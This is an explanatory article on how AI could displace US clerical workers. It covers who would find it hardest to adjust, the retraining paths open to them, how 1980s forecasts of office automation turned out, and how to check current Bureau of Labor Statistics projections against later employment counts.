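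Between 1980 and 2005, computers made managers and professionals more productive, and the places that adopted computers fastest gained well-paid residents who could buy more services. AI may not do the same, because programmers, analysts and writers are about as exposed to it as clerks are. If AI displaces many of these professionals too, service businesses will lose some of their best customers just as more people need service jobs.

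### Six million workers with few alternatives

Manning and Aguirre looked for the American workers who would find it hardest to recover from losing a job to AI. They scored 356 occupations, covering 96 percent of the workforce, on four equally weighted measures: workers' savings, how well their skills fit other jobs (giving more weight to growing ones), how densely populated their local job markets are, and the share of workers aged 55 or over. They ranked the occupations by average score and compared the ranking with Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 exposure ratings.

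Most highly exposed workers seem fairly well placed to adjust. Of the 37.1 million in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average capacity to do so. But 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity to adjust. The table lists some of the occupations and gives their capacity as the percentage of American workers who rank lower.

| Occupation | Workers | Exposure | Capacity to adjust |
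|---|---|---|---|
| Court, municipal and license clerks | 170,000 | 0.58 | 11 |
| General secretaries | 1.7 million | 0.59 | 14 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 157,000 | 0.50 | 15 |
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 0.50 | 22 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 0.62 | 23 |
| Receptionists | 965,000 | 0.58 | 30 |
| Marketing managers | 385,000 | 0.60 | 100 |

Marketing managers are as exposed to AI as secretaries but have much more to fall back on. Of the 6.1 million US workers who are highly exposed and have little to fall back on, about 90 percent do clerical work, and most of the rest are insurance sales agents. About 86 percent of the 6.1 million are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

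The 6.1 million figure depends heavily on the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from the 25th to the 30th percentile would add receptionists, who just miss it, and three smaller occupations, bringing the total to about 7.4 million. The group also includes medical secretaries, whose numbers have been growing quickly, and leaves out customer service representatives, for whom the evidence of AI displacement is strongest. So the ranking helps identify who would suffer most from losing a job, but not who is likely to lose one.

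The research Manning and Aguirre review suggests that older clerks may struggle to find new work. After losing a job, Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44. A study by Neffke and colleagues found that displaced workers who moved into more skilled occupations caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, but those who moved into less skilled ones never did. A secretary who becomes a cleaner is probably moving into a less skilled occupation.

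Most of this research covers layoffs in which related jobs survived elsewhere. Manning and colleagues warn that their index may be less informative about a period when AI affects several related occupations at once. If many clerks moved into child care, child care workers would become more vulnerable too, even though AI can do little of their work. The index therefore probably understates the difficulty if clerical jobs disappear quickly.

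### Who has a direct path to a growing job?

In a report from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that automation could reduce American labor demand by the equivalent of 36 million jobs by 2035, while growth creates more than 40 million. Much of the change in *Workforce in motion* would happen within occupations, but about 11 million workers, or 7 percent, might have to change occupation, with a range of 6 to 16 million.

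The report sorts these moves by whether the new occupation needs workers, how much the skills overlap, whether pay would fall and how long any legally required credentials take to earn. One worker in seven, or about 1.6 million, has a direct path, with little retraining and no loss of income. Almost half have what the report calls an unpaved path, with large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credentials to earn. The remaining 4 million or so would need some new skills or have to accept a pay cut.

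By this definition, a secretary who becomes a home aide is not on a direct path, even if an agency hires her the same week, because the new job pays less. The low share therefore does not measure how many people would find work of any kind.

McKinsey also expects the growing jobs to pay better than the shrinking ones. More than 70 percent of declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in offices, shops and transport, while about 60 percent of growing employment is in the highest-paid two-fifths. Deming and colleagues found a similar pattern in the years after 2016. Many displaced clerks would therefore have to move into better-paid work to find a growing job, and about 85 percent of those jobs require a credential.

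An employer that asks for a degree out of habit can stop asking, but only legislators or regulators can change a license requirement. Dropping those degree requirements would help clerks apply for office management jobs, but they would still need a license to wire houses.

Most of the 11 million would also have to enter a different field. *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026) reports that about 770,000 people a year would change fields, 3.6 times the historical average. About 788,000 a year made similar moves between 2019 and 2022, and McKinsey takes this as a sign that the economy can cope. But employers were competing for low-wage workers for much of that time, and that pace is easier to sustain for three years than for ten.

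Low-wage workers would be 7.6 times as likely as high-wage workers to need a new occupation. Black and Latino workers would be about 20 percent more likely than white workers to need one, and fewer of them would have a clear path to one (Gioino 2026, *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*).

### Training, location and physical demands

Displaced office workers would need little training for the lowest-paid in-person jobs. Restaurants and cleaning firms teach most recruits on the job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that home aides who work for certified home health or hospice agencies may have to complete a course or pass a test. That usually takes only weeks.

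Electricians usually train for four or five years as apprentices, and most states license them. Retraining could still pay off for a middle-aged secretary. If she spends four years earning $20.51 an hour, the median for electricians' helpers, she earns about $19,600 less in total than she would have in her old job. Once qualified, she earns about $15,600 a year more than she did as a secretary, so she recovers the loss in 15 months. A 50-year-old could come out well ahead by 60, provided that an employer takes her on and she can handle the physical work.

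The electrical trade is too small to take many people, however. If one in 20 of Manning and Aguirre's 6.1 million workers tried to become electricians, that would be about 305,000 people, equal to 40 percent of the electricians now employed. Practical nursing may suit more clerks. The roughly 650,000 licensed practical nurses earn a median of $30.96 an hour. They typically train for about a year and must pass a licensing exam. Medical and dental assistants earn about what a general secretary does. Medical assistants also book appointments and keep records, so a secretary would already know part of the job.

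Location matters more for in-person work than for office work. Gioino reports that 76 percent of the growing jobs in McKinsey's model can't be done remotely. The number of care jobs also varies widely between states. The Empire Center reports that New York had 171 home aides per 1,000 residents aged 65 or over in May 2024, about two and a half times the national average. A displaced clerk in a state that spends little on home care would find far fewer openings.

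Clerks with few other job options make up between 2.4 and 6.9 percent of workers in each metropolitan area, and the share is highest in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois. Care work may be hard to find in college towns because they have many secretaries and relatively few old people.

In-person jobs are also physically harder. Aides lift and turn people who can't move by themselves, and cooks and cleaners stand for most of a shift. A 60-year-old who has spent 30 years at a desk may be unable to do this full-time, and part-time work would reduce her income further. Some older clerks will probably retire early instead. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the unemployment figures will make the adjustment look smooth.

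Gender may determine where many displaced clerks go. Fewer than one in 20 electricians is a woman, so women who lose clerical jobs would have few female colleagues in that trade. Women already hold most care jobs, and care employment is growing, so care is the most likely destination for many of them. Trades and warehouse work are more familiar to men who leave office jobs, but few men enter care, the field with the most openings.

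## How far can job forecasts be trusted?

In the 1980s, as word processors and personal computers were reaching American offices, official statisticians expected nearly every kind of clerical job to grow and missed the collapse in typing jobs. Economists who expected computers to displace clerks were right about bank tellers, but the decline came about 25 years later than they predicted. Official statisticians again project slow change, but clerical employment has recently been falling several times faster than their latest projections imply.

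### What forecasters expected in the 1980s

Many people in the 1980s distrusted predictions of clerical job losses because earlier ones had been wrong. Riche (1982) recalls that when firms first bought computers for office work, forecasters often said the machines would displace large numbers of clerks. Yet the number of clerical workers grew from about 10 million in 1960 to nearly 19 million in 1982.

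The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast the size of each industry, then applied staffing ratios, the share of an industry's workers who hold a particular job. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) breaks down the bureau's projections for 1982 to 1995. The bureau expected general economic growth to add 273,500 typists to the 975,000 employed in 1982, a favorable mix of industries to add another 2,000, and lower staffing ratios to remove 121,600. This gave a forecast of 1.13 million typists in 1995, an increase of 16 percent. Using the same method, the bureau projected increases of 30 percent for secretaries and 26.5 percent for all clerical workers.

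Wassily Leontief, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, and Faye Duchin of New York University expected much more displacement. They mostly used the bureau's forecast of what customers would buy, but made their own estimates of how much labor computers would save. *Robocalypse Now*, by Autor and Salomons, quotes Leontief's 1983 comparison of workers with the farm horses that tractors replaced.

Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would affect all of typists' work, cut the labor by 80 percent and reach 70 percent of typists by 1990. The saving is 1 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent of the labor for a given amount of typing. They assumed that 24 percent of secretaries typed full-time and the rest typed a fifth of the time, so typing took up 39 percent of secretaries' hours and the saving was about 22 percent. Linked office systems would save more. The model projected that secretarial jobs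 would fall 7 percent by 1995 and clerical jobs 1 percent, while total employment grew by 34 percent. Even so, Leontief and Duchin thought the country could avoid dramatic unemployment by 2000.

Hunt and Hunt, researchers at the W.E. Upjohn Institute, objected that the 80 percent figure came from the most optimistic source available, an article in *Administrative Management*, the trade magazine that had campaigned for word processing centers. Other studies suggested savings of 20 to 50 percent. Leontief and Duchin also assumed that word processors would create no extra work, such as additional drafts. Because their model left out every source of productivity growth except computers, it projected that farm jobs would grow by 46 percent.

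Hunt and Hunt expected clerical jobs to grow at an average rate or slightly below it, and wrote that the number of secretarial jobs "will definitely increase." They were skeptical of David Roessner's forecast that speech recognition and artificial intelligence would sharply reduce clerical jobs in banking and insurance during the 1990s. They did not think anyone should base policy on forecasts about AI, which had been "kicking around research labs since the 1950s."

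Two public bodies took positions in between. The National Research Council's *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1986) projected that clerical jobs would grow by 10.5 percent between 1982 and 1995 even in the "most plausible worst case," about half as fast as all jobs. The panel thought machines would spread slowly and employers would use them more to improve services than to cut staff. The panel had asked Hunt and Hunt for their review, so its view was not fully independent of theirs.

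The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), written for Congress, gave a gloomier forecast, in which office jobs would most likely grow more slowly and eventually fall in number. One reason was that customers were starting to enter their own data at cash machines and on home computers. But the agency gave no figure or date for the fall, and it considered existing forecasting methods too weak to settle the question.

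### How the forecasts turned out

The table compares the 1995 forecasts that Hunt and Hunt reported with later counts of the same jobs.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1982 | Official projection for 1995 | Leontief and Duchin, change by 1995 | Jobs around 2000 | Jobs, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries | 2.30 million | 2.99 million | −7% (probably with typists) | 3.33 million (full-time only) | 3.28 million |
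| Typists | 975,000 | 1.13 million | – | 257,000 | 40,000 |
| Bank tellers | 472,000 | 613,000 | −18% | 527,000 (2002) | 329,000 |
| Data entry workers | 319,000 | 285,000 | – | – | 127,000 |
| Customer service representatives | 89,000 | 124,000 | – | – | 2.60 million |

The counts come from different surveys, and some definitions changed, so only the large differences mean much.

The bureau's worst error was forecasting growth in the number of typists, which instead fell by 74 percent between 1982 and 2000. It had lowered its staffing ratios to account for word processors, but that removed only 12.5 percent of typist jobs from the forecast. Much of the typing moved to secretaries and managers, a shift that a forecast based on typists' own productivity would have missed anyway.

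The bureau's forecast for secretaries was better, at least for the period it covered. A Labor Department estimate put their number at 3.35 million in 1994, more than the bureau had projected for 1995. The steep fall came after 2000. Hunt and Hunt were right about the decade after their forecast and wrong about the longer run, which they had warned against forecasting.

Leontief and Duchin's forecast was more accurate than this record suggests if secretaries and typists are counted together. Their 1982 figure of 4.95 million is too high for secretaries alone, so it almost certainly includes typists. They expected 4.59 million by 1995. In 2000, the two occupations had about 3.6 million full-time employees, or about 4.5 million workers in total if a fifth of all workers were part-time.

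The forecasts were also roughly right about how fast the machines would spread, since most secretaries used a computer at work by 1989. But typists accounted for most of the decline by 2000.

Leontief and Duchin's forecast for bank tellers was wrong mainly about timing. They expected 404,000 tellers by 1995. If the number fell steadily between the official counts for 2016 and 2025, it reached that level around 2021. The bureau was wrong about the direction, but its forecast was closer than theirs for the first 20 years. Roessner's forecast was also early. Software that understands speech is now answering customers' calls, about 30 years after he expected such systems to displace clerks.

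The 1982 clerical total included cashiers and teachers' aides, whom statisticians now class elsewhere. Without them, there were 16.7 million clerical jobs in 1982, and the bureau expected 20.8 million in 1995. The closest modern group, office and administrative support, had 19.5 million jobs in May 2019 and 17.8 million in May 2025. There were still more clerical jobs in 2019 than when Leontief and Duchin expected the number to start falling. But the group is now only about 6 percent larger than in 1982, while total employment has grown by about 70 percent. That result, over four decades, is worse than the National Research Council's worst case, which covered 13 years.

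Customer service helps explain why the total held up so long. The bureau counted 89,000 customer service representatives in 1982 and expected 124,000 by 1995, but there are now 2.6 million. Part of the increase is relabeling, because other clerks used to answer customers' questions. Even so, the increase is more than twice the number of typing jobs lost. Forecasters could see which tasks word processors would take over, but they had no similar way to predict the rise of call centers.

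### The official projections for 2025 to 2035

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), total employment will grow by 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million. Healthcare support will grow by 13.3 percent, faster than any other major group. Office and administrative support will shrink by 4.0 percent, or 752,100 jobs, the largest loss of any group. The bureau says AI and other automation tools are likely to reduce demand for several occupations in this group.

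The projected decline varies widely within the group. TechInformed reports that the bureau expects 34 percent fewer word processors and typists, 28 percent fewer telephone operators and 26 percent fewer data entry keyers. It expects only 5 percent fewer customer service representatives, but that is a loss of 141,800 jobs. The bureau attributes the fall in typing jobs partly to other workers doing their own typing, a change it still expects to displace typists half a century after the first word processing centers.

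Staffing ratios are still central to the method. Suppose insurers employ a million people, and 100 in every 1,000 are claims clerks. If the industry grows by 5 percent and the ratio stays the same, the number of clerks rises from 100,000 to 105,000. If analysts expect software to reduce the ratio to 90, they would forecast 94,500. The forecast depends mostly on their judgment about the ratio, because few industries grow or shrink enough in a decade to outweigh a large change in it.

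The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes such adjustments conservatively, for example when it has convincing evidence of a long-term structural change. Past data cannot show the effect of a new technology, and a software demonstration does not show that employers will reorganize around it. Hunt and Hunt described the same policy in 1986 and thought the bureau was discounting expert opinion because technology had changed the mix of occupations much less than experts had predicted. Mistakes are also easy to correct, since the bureau now revises its projections every year.

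Cautious forecasting works well when a technology changes jobs slowly, as with secretaries before 2000, but badly when it changes them quickly, as with typists. The projection for customer service therefore looks more doubtful than the one for data entry, where the bureau already expects employment to fall steeply. The next table shows the ten-year projections as average yearly changes, alongside the employer survey's recent figures.

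| Occupation | Official projection, per year | Average per year, 2019–24 | May 2024 to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All office and administrative support | −0.4% | −1.4% | −2.6% |
| Customer service representatives | −0.5% | −1.4% | −4.8% |
| Data entry keyers | −3.0% | −3.3% | −6.1% |

Customer service lost nearly as large a share of its jobs in that year as the bureau expects it to lose in the next ten. If the whole group kept shrinking at its 2019–24 pace, it would lose about 13 percent by 2035, more than three times what the bureau projects. At the latest pace, it would lose 23 percent. The bureau could be right if part of the recent fall was a correction after over-hiring, or if companies stop moving support work abroad. But its projection requires the decline to slow while the software is improving.

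### What if AI does most computer work within years?

Some people expect much faster change. Sam Altman has predicted it for customer support, and many Claude users expected AI to do most of their tasks within a year. Neither prediction gives a number of jobs, but arithmetic like Leontief and Duchin's can produce one. Both columns in the table are invented. The slow column reproduces the official projection, and the fast column assumes that AI soon does most computer-based work.

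| Assumption | Slow change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clerks' time spent on tasks AI can do | 70% | 70% |
| Share of those tasks for which employers use AI | 35% | 80% |
| Labor saved where they use it | 30% | 70% |
| Growth in the amount of clerical work | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Years until this happens | 10 | 5 |
| Change in clerical jobs | −4% | −37% |

In the fast case, AI saves 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 39 percent, of the labor needed for a given amount of clerical work. Office and administrative support jobs would fall from 17.8 million to about 11.2 million in five years. Both cases assume that AI is equally capable of doing clerks' tasks, but they differ in how widely employers use it, how much human work remains when they do, and how soon.

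Current use is much closer to the slow case. Meng and Chen's figures imply that AI saves about a quarter of the labor on the tasks people use it for, and they use it for only 4 to 6 percent of their working hours. Klarna's chatbot handled two-thirds of customer chats but did the work of less than a quarter of the company's agents.

The best argument for rapid displacement is that these numbers describe people working with AI, while the newest systems can finish some tasks alone, unlike a word processor, which still needed a typist. AI agents' rapid progress on freelance projects suggests that the saving per task could also rise quickly. Employers can also adopt AI without buying a machine for every desk.

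Easy adoption alone is limited evidence that jobs will soon disappear. The Office of Technology Assessment expected office automation to spread quickly because firms could buy it cheaply, a few tasks at a time. Computers did spread quickly, but secretarial jobs did not fall steeply until a decade later.

The amount of clerical work also matters, and Leontief and Duchin probably underestimated how much it would grow. In the fast case, clerical work would have to grow by about 64 percent to keep every clerk employed. Growth on that scale within five years is very unlikely, though firms might well send more letters and answer more questions.

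### Which figures would prove a forecast wrong?

The employer survey is the simplest test of the official projection. A 4 percent loss from the May 2025 count would leave about 17.0 million office and administrative support jobs, and a 5 percent loss in customer service would leave about 2.47 million. The bureau expects employment to fall to these levels in 2035. If the May 2027 counts are lower than that, the projection will have understated the losses, unless employment recovers by 2035.

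In the fast scenario, clerical employment falls by about 9 percent a year. The survey would show this only gradually because it pools three years of responses. If such a fall began suddenly, the published count would drop by roughly 3 percent in the first year, 6 percent in the second and 9 percent in the third. The latest drop, 2.6 percent, could therefore be the start of a very fast decline or an ordinary speed-up. Two more years of drops of around 3 percent would rule out the fast scenario for that period.

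Payroll records can give an earlier warning. At the firms in the ADP sample, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, so desk work had not begun to collapse there by then. Monthly employment in customer service and data entry at all ages would be the more useful figure for clerks, since a fall limited to people in their early twenties could equally result from slower hiring.

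Healthcare support employment has to grow about 1.3 percent a year to meet its projection. Slower growth would undermine the expectation that care work will keep expanding while office work shrinks, even if the clerical forecast is accurate.

The bureau plans to publish its 2026 to 2036 projections next year. Each new edition starts from the latest employment count, so a year of heavy clerical losses would lower the starting point and could leave the projected percentage decline unchanged. Anyone checking the August 2026 forecast should compare later counts with its 2025 starting point.
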